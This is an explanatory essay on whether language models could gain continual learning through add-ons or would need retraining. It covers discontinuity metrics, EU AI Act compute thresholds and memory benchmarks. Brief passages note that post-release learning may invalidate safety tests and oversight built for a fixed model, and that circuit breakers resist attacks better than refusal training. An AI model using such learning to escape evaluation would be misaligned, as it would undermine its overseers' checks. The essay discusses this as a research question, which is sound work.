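# Bolt-on modules versus full retraining for a missing AI capability

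## The missing-ingredient question and the terms it needs

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write working software, and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. But many researchers think these models lack something that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with the full range of human mental abilities) would need. They most often name continual learning, the ability to gain knowledge and skill from experience over time without losing earlier learning.

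If they are right, developers might add the missing ability to existing models, or they might have to train a new kind of network from scratch. Some people expect the first route to bring a sudden jump in AI everywhere at once, and the second to bring slower change with more warning.

### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Its architecture specifies how many layers the calculation has, what each layer computes and how results pass between layers. Nearly all current language models use the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each token becomes a list of numbers. Each layer first updates every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it, a step called attention, and then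 performs a further calculation on each list separately. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs again.

Two networks with the same architecture can differ completely in ability, because the ability lies in the weights. These start out random, as *Teaching AI to learn* (from the AI news site Transformer) explains, and training adjusts them until the network does something useful. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, the network works through an enormous body of text and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right tokens more probable. This lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next.

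Post-training trains the same network further. Developers may fine-tune it on examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The reward can reflect human ratings or come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described training on such checks as the "new major stage" of 2025, in a review that Willison (2025) quotes.

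When training ends, the company freezes the weights and copies them to machines in its data centres. One set of weights serves many users at once. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, points out that this sharing provides much of the efficiency of running a model. The fleet is all the copies of AI models in use at a given time, across companies and users.

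A conversation with a user doesn't change a model's weights. It takes place in the context window, the text the model can take into account at once, which holds the user's instructions, any documents and the exchange so far. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* estimates that a window of 128,000 tokens holds about as much as a 300-page book, and some windows now exceed a million tokens.

### What it means to lack an ingredient

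People who say AI models have a missing ingredient usually mean that the models lack an ability or mechanism that general AI needs, and that making them bigger in the same way will not supply it. A model can also do badly at a task because it is too small or has seen too few examples, but more training of the usual sort would fix that.

One such claim concerns continual learning. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, described the gap in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Patel sometimes writes essays with a language model, passage by passage. The first few suggestions are bad. After Patel rewrites a paragraph and shows the model the result, the next suggestions can be good, so the model has picked up something about Patel's taste. It loses all of this when the session ends. A human editor would have kept those lessons and added to them for months. *Are We in a Continual Learning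 Overhang?* compares the model's condition to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories and can follow a conversation but form no new memories.

Chatbots seem to remember their users because they save notes in a separate database and read them back into the context window, while their weights stay the same. Patel doubts that notes can carry a skill. In Patel's example, a student tries the saxophone once, writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to the next beginner, who does the same. However good the notes, no student in the series would be able to play. *Continual Learning*, a blog essay, separates good storage, which lets a system look up what happened, from continual learning, which also changes how the system handles the next case. The essay reports that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues scored AI models against a list of human mental abilities in 2025, and that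 the score for storing long-term memories was effectively zero. New releases do not close the gap either. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* distinguishes a company that updates its models more often from a model that updates its own weights after identifying how it failed.

One obstacle to training the model on each day's conversations is catastrophic forgetting. A network stores what it has learned across all its weights, so training on something new tends to overwrite something old. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and according to Transformer, it is no less of a problem in large ones.

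The other obstacle is that changing the weights takes a lot of data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, from June 2026, illustrates this with Llama 3, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. As Llama 3 reads a conversation, it builds a temporary record that grows by about 320 kilobytes per token. Its weights take up 16 bits each and were trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.075 bits per token. The temporary record holds about 35 million times more bits per token, which may help explain why a model can learn from a single example in context but needs a great many to learn the same thing in its weights. Cursor Tab, a product that suggests edits to programmers, does learn steadily from its users. But it learns only which suggestions they accept, and it does so from more than 400 million requests a day, far more data than any single workplace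 produces about its own habits.

Researchers have begun to measure the ability directly. *Continual Learning Bench* tests AI systems on series of tasks in six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and strategic games. The tasks in a series share a hidden structure, such as the layout of a codebase or an opponent's habits. Only a system that carries its experience from one task to the next can discover the structure and improve.

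Researchers disagree about whether anything is missing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay that models differ from human learners only in degree. Models are worse than people at judging whether they have done well, and they learn less from each attempt, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt also thought that something other than learning on the job was limiting the models on most useful tasks. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher quoted in Transformer, expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. If either is right, ordinary progress will close the gap and there is no ingredient to add. By contrast, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton has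 co-founded a company to build agents that learn from their own experience.

Events since 2025 have made the gap look stranger but have not settled the argument. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still holds that models lack basic learning abilities, and remarks that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the hardest in mathematics, but cannot do the job of Patel's video editor. So a model can evidently do very difficult work without the ingredient. The claim that it is missing is most plausible for jobs that depend on knowing one particular workplace.

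### Takeoff and discontinuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, or from modest to overwhelming effects on the world. It can be fast or slow. A discontinuity is a single advance that puts some measure of progress well above its earlier trend. Takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity. If AI speeds up AI research, each step may come only a little sooner than the last, and the whole process may still be over quickly.

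The usual way to size a discontinuity comes from AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), the work of a group that studies the future of AI. It counts the years of past progress that would have produced the same gain. Suppose a measure stood at *x*₀ and had been rising by *r* a year, and that *t* years later it stands at *x*. The size of the jump is then

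(*x* − *x*₀) / *r* − *t*.

In the group's illustration, a measure starts at 600 and rises by 2 a year. Five years later, a new invention takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in 5 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

Computer chess is a real example. AI Impacts' 2018 page shows the ratings of the best chess programs jumping in 2007 by the equivalent of a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. The group's later study, *Historic trends in chess AI*, dates the jump to 2008 and puts it at four years of progress, partly due to faster computers in the rating contest. The study found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018.

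In 2018, when it had verified around five jumps of more than about ten years, AI Impacts concluded that such jumps seem to be rare in technology generally. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), its survey last updated in 2020, found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of 38 trends, which ranged from bridge spans to explosives. But the researchers had picked trends that they suspected of jumping, so the figure is a loose upper bound on how common jumps are. Many of the trends were also too irregular for a jump to mean much, and only 12 contained a jump of a century or more that stood clearly outside the earlier pattern. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that discontinuities had turned out more common than expected, "though still not that common". "Rare" remains a fair starting point for a trend picked at random, but a weaker one for a technology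 that people already have particular reasons to suspect of jumping.

The survey's other AI case, AlexNet, gave a similar result to chess. This neural network greatly improved image recognition in 2012, but it did not produce a jump of more than ten years' worth of progress. The comparison uses only two years of earlier contest results.

AI Impacts leaves out cases in which a measure rises from zero for the first time, because any first step from zero would count as infinitely large. An ability that models wholly lack starts at zero, so the first model to learn on the job would register as an infinite jump in that ability even if it changed the world little. To count, the jump has to appear on a broader scale that was already rising, such as the value of the work that AI can do.

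A jump could show up in the broader measure. Grace describes how aeroplanes grew faster for years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop. In 1919 one did, about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Range and speed had both improved gradually, but speed made no difference to the record until the range was sufficient. A missing ingredient might hold back the rest of a model's abilities in the same way. This depends on the ingredient working well when it first arrives. If early versions are poor, people will use them for a few jobs first and then for more, and the broader measure will rise without a jump.

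### Two claims to test

The first claim is that if developers can supply the missing ingredient through a bolt-on addition, a change that keeps most of what an existing model has learned, there will be a fleet-wide jump. This is a large rise in ability that reaches most of the fleet within weeks or a few months. The trained weights, which are the expensive part, already exist, and companies can send out an update quickly. Patel forecast in 2025 that solving continual learning would bring a huge discontinuity in the models' value, after some imperfect early versions. AI Impacts argues that easy copying can amplify a jump but not create one.

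The second claim is that the transition will be slower if the ingredient needs a new architecture. Developers would have to train the new network from scratch, starting from random weights, and it would have to catch up with mature models before many people had reason to switch.

Neither conclusion follows from its condition alone. An addition could be technically easy and still spread slowly because it costs too much to run or works only for some tasks. A company could train a new architecture privately and release it when it was already far ahead.

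The answer affects how much warning governments, employers and the public would get before AI became much more capable. It also affects whether safety tests apply to the models that people end up using. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many methods of testing and aligning AI assume one unchanging model. At Davos in January 2026, according to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" once models keep learning after release.

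## Adding to a model or building a new one: where the line falls

Both claims depend on the difference between adding to a model and building a new one. The simplest way to tell them apart is by where training starts. A new model starts from random weights and has to learn everything again, including spelling and grammar. Several degrees of change lie between leaving a network alone and replacing it, and they differ in how fast an ability could spread.

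### Four degrees of change

The lightest change is to leave the network as it is and add something outside it, such as a search tool, better instructions or a file of notes. Schiestle and Imbrie (2025) call the result a compound AI system in *AI System-to-Model Innovation*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Such a system contains at least one model, plus other components that handle the data in ways the model did not learn.

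Further training changes the weights but not the architecture. All ordinary post-training works this way, including the training that produces reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

A retrofit changes the architecture as well. Developers insert new parts into a trained network, or replace old ones, and then train it a little further so the parts work together. Researchers have used retrofits to make looped networks, which run the same layers several times, and to give a Llama model parts of Hope, a Google design whose weights keep changing during use.

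At the far end is training from scratch. The architecture may be new, but it doesn't have to be.

### Four tests

The first thing to check is whether a change reuses trained weights, because a company has already paid for those. All three kinds of addition reuse them, unlike training from scratch.

A second test is how much computing the addition takes, as a share of what went into the original model. A third is whether the model keeps its old abilities. Reusing the weights doesn't guarantee this, since further training can overwrite earlier learning. For example, a model that could learn on the job but had forgotten how to program would have lost much of what made it worth extending.

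The last test is whether one version of the fix works on models from different makers. Any language model can read notes stored as text, so one company could sell the same memory product to users of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. A change to the weights that improves one model would be meaningless in another, because networks that start from different random weights arrange their knowledge differently. Makers could reuse only the training data, the code and the design of any new part, and each would still have to train and check its own models.

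### The costs for one model

Suppose a model took 10²⁶ operations to train, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the EU's executive reads its AI law, give a rule of thumb for large transformers that use all their weights on every token:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

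Here *C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens. The factor is 6 because processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how the weights should change takes about four more. A model with one trillion weights would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 16.7 trillion tokens.

The guidelines also relate computing time to the number of operations, which equals the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they run, each chip's top speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieve. The table assumes 100,000 chips like those in one of the Commission's examples, which have a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second and run at half that speed. The token counts for further training and for the retrofit are illustrative, and the retrofit's compute figure leaves out the weights of the new parts.

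| Change | Tokens | Operations | Share of original | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside addition | none | none | 0% | none |
| Further training | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 0.06% | 20 minutes |
| Retrofit | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2% | 7 hours |
| Training from scratch | 16.7 trillion | 10²⁶ | 100% | 23 days |

Training from scratch costs more than 80 times as much as the retrofit, yet a company with this many chips could finish it in less than a month. With a tenth as many chips, it would take nearly eight months. So if a new architecture does cause a long delay at the richest companies, most of that delay must come from something other than the final training run, such as failed experiments or the work of making a new design as good as a mature one.

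The tests can give different results even in this simple case. If the company trained its model on another 8 trillion tokens, it would reuse every weight but still spend 48% of the original cost. That is clearly an addition by the first test, but by cost it is about halfway to a new model.

Cost is also a poor guide to how much a change matters. Schiestle and Imbrie point out that the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5 took new training methods as well as more computing. Without fine-tuning, the models could get stuck repeating themselves or produce trivial and unhelpful text. A missing ingredient might be cheap to add and still change what the model can do.

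For the two claims about speed, the best dividing line is whether a method reuses the existing weights and preserves old abilities. Cost and portability then help show how quickly an addition could reach the fleet.

### Three hard cases

#### A new architecture that learns from an old model

In distillation, a trained model (the teacher) helps to train another (the student). Ordinary pretraining shows a network only the token that came next. A teacher can supply its probabilities for every possible next token, which also tells the student which other tokens were nearly right. A common method is to adjust the student's weights to reduce

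Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*),

where *p* is the teacher's probability for a token, *q* is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The result is zero when the two agree exactly.

The student can have a different architecture. Much of this research turns transformers into networks that need less computation to handle long texts. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention. Mamba, a rival design, keeps a running summary of fixed size instead. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Data Efficient Any Transformer-to-Mamba Distillation via Attention Bridge*, write that the differences between the two designs make it hard to transfer knowledge efficiently. Their method adds a small temporary connection that lets the student learn from both the teacher's attention calculations and its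 final answers. The method helped most when training data was limited, and it adds no computation once the student is in use.

A student that starts from random weights and learns only from a teacher's outputs counts as trained from scratch under the first test. Yet it can retain many of the teacher's abilities with a fraction of the compute used to train the teacher. If a student as large as the example model needed a tenth as many tokens, its training would take 10²⁵ operations, plus about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to run the teacher. The total is 13% of the operations used to train the original model.

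Other projects keep part of the teacher itself. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (2025) explains that researchers turned to converting trained transformers because pretraining more efficient designs from scratch takes a lot of resources. They replace most of the attention layers with more efficient ones, typically leaving full attention in one layer in four or one in eight. Such a conversion is a retrofit because it starts from trained weights, even though the resulting architecture is new.

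Methods for distilling one architecture into another have improved. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) describes a 2024 project that distilled transformers into the Hyena architecture, but only for networks with fewer than 70 million weights. Another 2024 project turned Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with about 1.3 billion weights, into a mixture of transformer and Mamba. *On-the-Fly Adaptive Distillation of Transformer to Dual-State Linear Attention* (2025) describes the loss of performance as slight. These models are still far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers wanted to make models cheaper to run rather than add a new ability. A teacher model that cannot learn on the job cannot pass that skill on. Distillation could give a new architecture a head start on other abilities, but the missing one would have to come from the architecture itself or from later training.

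#### An old architecture trained again on new data

Suppose the missing ingredient were a kind of data, such as records of people getting better at a job over several months, and it worked only if it were included from the start of pretraining. Developers would then have to train from scratch even if they kept the transformer architecture unchanged.

This case and the converted transformers show that a new architecture and training from scratch, which the second claim treats as one thing, can each occur without the other. Any delay depends mainly on whether the company can keep the trained weights. An unchanged architecture would at least save some time afterwards, because the company's existing software and chips already suit it.

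#### A small trained module beside a frozen model

Researchers at the Center for AI Safety developed a method for finding the pattern inside a network that corresponds to a concept such as honesty or happiness. They can store the pattern as a list of numbers, called a control vector, and add or subtract it while the model runs to make its answers more or less honest. The method takes very little compute compared with pretraining, and because the model's weights stay frozen, removing the vector restores the original model exactly.

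Schiestle and Imbrie count this as a compound system because the developers obtain the vectors separately from the model. They apply the same rule to an old dispute about GPT-4. GPT-4 was rumoured to consist of eight "experts" and a gate that chose which of them handled each input, and observers argued over whether that made it one model or eight. Under the CSET rule, it is one model if the developers trained the gate and the experts together, and a compound system if they trained eight models separately and put an independent gate in front.

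That rule suits the history of a technique but is less helpful for judging how fast it could spread. A control vector fits one network and would be useless in another company's model, so it would spread like a retrofit. A separately trained search program that gives the model documents as text would spread like any other outside addition, because every language model can read them. In practice, what passes between the module and the model matters more than whether developers trained them together.

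### How additions move into the model

An ingredient's place on the scale can change over time. CSET's paper describes cases of what it calls system-to-model innovation, in which people first built an ability around a model and developers later trained it into the model.

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. It used one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who was winning, and a search program used both to look ahead. AlphaGo's training began with games played by human experts. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in late 2017, kept the search program outside the network but used a single network for both jobs and learned only by playing against itself. After 72 hours of training, it beat the earlier program, which had trained for months, by 100 games to 0.

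Training from scratch was quicker here than the work it replaced, but Go is a favorable case because a program can generate its own practice games and the rules determine exactly who won each one. A language model needs an enormous amount of human writing before it is much use.

Language models have gone through similar changes. Users found that models did better on hard problems when asked to reason step by step, and OpenAI then trained its o1 model to do this unprompted. Developers also built search programs that find relevant documents and place them in the context window. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, later fine-tuned its Command R models to use these documents better. Researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, went further with OneGen, in which one network both finds the documents and writes the answer. When the CSET paper came out in July 2025, there was no evidence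 that OneGen was widely used.

Some of the same researchers also built the idea behind control vectors into the model itself. They developed circuit breakers, a form of fine-tuning that interrupts a model's internal processing when it heads towards a harmful answer. Schiestle and Imbrie report that circuit breakers withstood attacks better than training a model to refuse, and made the model only slightly less helpful.

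Separate parts are practical for trying out an idea because they are easy to extend and replace, and anyone with access to a model can build them. Once the idea works, a single training process may do the same job more efficiently. But these cases were chosen to illustrate the move into the model, without a count of the additions that never made it. Databases and web search, for example, still sit outside the models that use them. Useful additions move into the model often enough to expect it, but nobody has shown that this is the rule.

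Saved notes already provide a crude form of continual learning outside the weights. If notes improve enough to supply much of the benefit, a later version inside the weights will add less, and the fleet-wide jump in capability will be smaller. Patel argues that notes cannot convey a skill. If that is right, most of the gain will come only when developers find a way to train the ability in.

### Where EU law draws the line

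Regulators have had to decide when a changed model counts as a new one. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose AI model (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the European market) must document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the provider must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents.

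The Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, it does so only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computing that went into the original model. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission describes this as exceptional and expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold.

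For the example model, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, or 5.6 trillion tokens of further training. A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute must instead use a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 560 billion tokens. The 200-billion-token retrofit stays below both. A start-up could therefore add a missing ingredient to a model with downloadable weights and never reach the indicator, however much more capable the model became. The underlying test is still whether the change is significant, and the legal commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that this calls for case-by-case judgement. An ingredient that takes little compute to add but has large effects would be a significant change that falls below the indicator.

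The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines that contain the one-third threshold, but they are not binding law, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. The Digital Omnibus package amended the Act in July 2026, but the changes listed in *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, do not affect the threshold. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

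Outside additions do not count towards the one-third figure, since they involve no model training, but they can still bring legal duties. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, explains that a company that changes another provider's AI system may become the new provider if the change makes the system high-risk.

The European Commission treats distillation more lightly than a retrofit. It counts the computing that produced any existing weights a developer builds on, but not the computing that trained a distillation teacher. The total for a retrofitted version of the example model would therefore include the full 10²⁶ operations. A student with half as many weights, trained on a tenth as many tokens, would total about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, including those used to run the teacher. That is below the level at which the law presumes systemic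 risk, although the Commission can still designate such a model if it proves capable enough.

The Commission draws the line differently for a company that changes its own model. It treats everything the company does to a model from the large pretraining run onward, before or after release, as part of the same model. If a leading AI company gave its existing model the ability to learn on the job, even through an expensive retrofit, the guidelines would not count the result as a new model. The company would have to update its documents and, for a model with systemic risk, keep reassessing the dangers. It would have to start again as the provider of a new model only if it trained from random weights.

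## External memory and other additions that leave the weights alone

A model works only from its weights and the text in its context window, so developers who leave the weights alone have to change the text. External memory stores information outside the model and adds some of it to the window when a later task needs it. Most recent work on external memory concerns agents, which are models that a program runs in a loop so they can use tools and carry out long tasks.

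### How external memory works

The simplest store is a complete record of past sessions, including the user's requests and everything the agent did and saw. The agent can also write notes, which are short files about whatever seems worth keeping. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) adds a wiki that gathers scattered information into linked pages by topic, and a short text that the program puts in the context window at the start of every session. 박 (2026) describes both additions for Korean developers in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*.

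When a new task arrives, something has to pick out the entries that matter. A common kind of search program turns each stored passage into a list of numbers, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same with the new question, and compares the two lists *a* and *b* by calculating

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |*a*| and |*b*| are the lengths of the lists treated as arrows in space. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The program copies the highest-scoring passages into the context window, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An agent can also search the files itself, by keyword or by following links.

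Long tasks need compression as well. An agent that reads and writes 300,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token window on its fourth day. Before that happens, the program has the model summarise the work so far and continue from the summary. This process, called compaction, can reduce hours of work to a few thousand tokens, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* The essay also describes Context-Folding, which trains an agent to branch off for each subtask and then replace the steps with a short summary. With this method, the agent needs about a tenth as much active context.

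Some systems also clean up the memory store between sessions. In Anthropic's version, called dreaming, the model rereads old session records, corrects its notes, merges duplicates and chooses what to load at the start of the next session.

### One lesson from Monday to Friday

One task in *Continual Learning Bench* uses a database of product reviews that lists electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars, without labeling the units. Suppose an agent discovers the rule on Monday, after reporting that a pair of headphones costs $4,999. On Friday, someone asks it for the average price of a camera.

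The agent might never have written the lesson down, or it might have written down a bad guess, such as "all prices are in cents". In a test described in the blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), an agent program went through 600 sessions without creating its long-term store. In another case, two Claude models worked on the same database task, and the older Sonnet 4.6 recorded only untested guesses, while Opus 5 recorded rules it had checked, according to *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's research.

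If the company converts every price to dollars by Wednesday, an agent that trusts its old note will be wrong by a factor of 100. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Anthropic saw a similar failure when Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red*. Claude recorded a building's position wrongly and kept walking in circles until dreaming compared the note with the original record and corrected it.

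Compaction on Thursday could keep the fact that the agent answered fourteen pricing questions but drop the detail about cents. The agent could then recover the lesson only from the full record.

On Friday, the search has to find a note that mentions headphones when the question is about cameras. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent program that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected six memory entries before seeing each puzzle. The right rule reached the model on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available. The model also has to apply the note once it is in the context window.

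So the agent must write the lesson down correctly, keep it up to date, preserve it through compression, find it and use it. If each step had an independent 90% chance of success, the agent would have a 59% chance of still using the lesson at the end of the week.

### Measuring an addition in training compute

Researchers measured how much additions like these raised scores on ordinary benchmarks before they tested learning over a series of tasks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for the results, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to give the same improvement.

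Calculating the gain from an addition starts with measuring the score of a model trained with compute *C*, both without and with the addition. The gain is *C*′/*C*, where *C*′ is the estimated compute that a model without the addition would need to reach the higher score.

For example, suppose a model scores 60% on a test without a memory and 67% with one, and that scores on this test rise by 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in training compute. Gaining 7 points through training alone would take 10^0.7, or about 5, times as much compute, so the memory has a compute-equivalent gain of about 5.

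The researchers used results from published papers instead of running experiments, so they could often estimate only a minimum gain. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain from tool use was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

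"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveys tools, prompting, ways of choosing between several answers, better fine-tuning data, and scaffolding, meaning programs that organise a model's work. An addition's gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. Most of the additions had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. One form of memory, which looked up text similar to the passage the model was predicting, had a gain of more than 43 on one dataset and less on others. Installing it took up to 3.3% of the training compute, and it added less than 10% to the compute needed to run the model. Other additions took much more compute to run. One agent program needed no training but used about 80 times as much compute per answer.

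If developers were multiplying training compute by four every year, and nothing else was improving, a gain of 20 would be worth a little over two years of progress, but only on one benchmark. The same survey estimated that training models to follow instructions brought a gain of more than 3,900 on tests of that skill, but no gain on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate and did not know how far the gains would add up when combined.

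Their main concern was who could make these improvements. They cited an estimate that the compute to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. One per cent of that is $500,000, and some additions cost only about $5,000, so many more people could extend a leading model than could train one. They suggested that developers leave a safety buffer by putting protective measures in place before a model's own abilities reach a dangerous level.

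The survey dates from December 2023, and its unit is poorly suited to measuring a missing capability. *C*′ is infinite if no amount of ordinary training would produce the capability. A model that looks up similar text can also score better on its first question without doing any better on its hundredth.

### Whether agents with memory improve

*Continual Learning Bench*, from June 2026, measures that improvement directly. The researchers run each system twice on the same series of problems. In one run it keeps its experience, and in the other it starts every problem afresh. They report the improvement as a share of the room there was to improve:

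normalised gain = (*r*₁ − *r*₀) / (*r*ₘ − *r*₀),

where *r*₁ is the average score with experience, *r*₀ the average without it, and *r*ₘ the highest average possible. A system that rose from 0.4 to 0.55 on a scale that ends at 1 would have a gain of 25%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole history of the task in its context window and no other memory, had a gain of 25.4%. The researchers concluded that keeping the history works better than specialised memory systems. Their results are more mixed for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which they paired with the most kinds of memory.

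| Memory used with GPT-5.4 | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Whole history in the window | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Codex, a coding agent that compacts its history | 14.6% | $27.20 |
| ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| A notepad the model rewrites at every turn | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

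Mem0 did as well as the full history here, even though the test favored the full history because no series had more than 120 problems. In a real job, an agent would have to search or compress its history after several months of work.

The best system's learning was clearest when it had to forecast furniture sales or keep a map of which radio channels were in use. It improved very little at fixing a codebase, beating a predictable poker opponent or estimating survival from medical studies with misleading correlations. Nobody yet knows how a person would score, though Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the benchmark, is working on human results for some of the tasks.

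*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) examines how the choice of tasks affects such a test. It compares two kinds of series of coding, research and language problems: some designed so that answers, evidence or methods from early tasks would be useful in later ones, and ordinary series without that guarantee. The ordinary series hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the designed series distinguished them more clearly. On ordinary series and on new tasks outside the series, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse. A real job probably lies somewhere between the two kinds of series, so a high score on tasks designed for reuse will tend to overstate how well a memory system would work in practice.

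Both benchmarks appeared before the newest models. In late November 2026, the public leaderboard for *Continual Learning Bench* still listed only the original twelve systems. But Anthropic ran newer models on the benchmark's database task, starting a new session for each question so that only the agent's files carried over. According to 박, memory raised the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.655 to 0.838 and that of Sonnet 5.5 from 0.644 to 0.833. If the maximum score is 1, each model gained about 53% of the possible improvement. In the earlier tests, the coding agent Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 gained 43.6% on this task, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because it kept one continuous conversation.

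The task suits written notes because the agent needs to learn facts about one database and receives the correct answer after every question. Opus 5, the previous version, scored 0.564 without memory. The new version gained 0.091 over that score from being a better model and another 0.183 from its notes.

Another new test, Continual-ARC, gave a much less favourable result. It presents small grid puzzles that disappear for a while and return in a new form. Agents have a fixed budget for feedback, so a useful memory should reduce how much they use on the second visit. Three agent programs running GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, saved almost nothing when they chose which notes to keep. One of them retrieved its notes on nearly every return, but the notes contained only general advice. *Told what to keep, they keep it* reports that when the agents were told to store one runnable program for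 each puzzle, they saved between 17% and 62% of the budget use that learning could have avoided.

Instructions can also do harm. 杨 reports that Anthropic's agents benefited less from memory when told to record only their failures. In *Pokémon Red*, the model's own judgement mattered a great deal. The old Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files in 10,000 steps, spent much of its effort searching them and won one of the game's badges. Fable 5 kept about ten files and won four, and Opus 5.5 finished the game. The weaker models already had the basic arrangement, an agent with a folder of files, but much of its value came later, as the models improved.

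### Learning new things and keeping old ones

Storing lessons outside the weights avoids catastrophic forgetting because the weights don't change. But external memory has a similar problem. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) point out in *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory* that a context window can hold only a limited number of memories, so old and new ones compete for space. An agent that favours recent notes adapts quickly but loses old lessons, while one that favours established notes keeps old lessons but adapts slowly.

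*Continual Learning Bench* separates stability from plasticity by changing the conditions partway through a task. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a change, when the agent has only its older experience to go on. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, as feedback on the new conditions comes in. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and the systems that kept the whole history were the most plastic. GPT-5.4 with the whole history had one of the highest overall gains but almost no stability, which means it was mostly relearning each set of conditions as it went.

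Agents also kept mistaken beliefs they had formed early, even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. An employer might reasonably prefer an agent that learns less but can drop a belief when evidence contradicts it.

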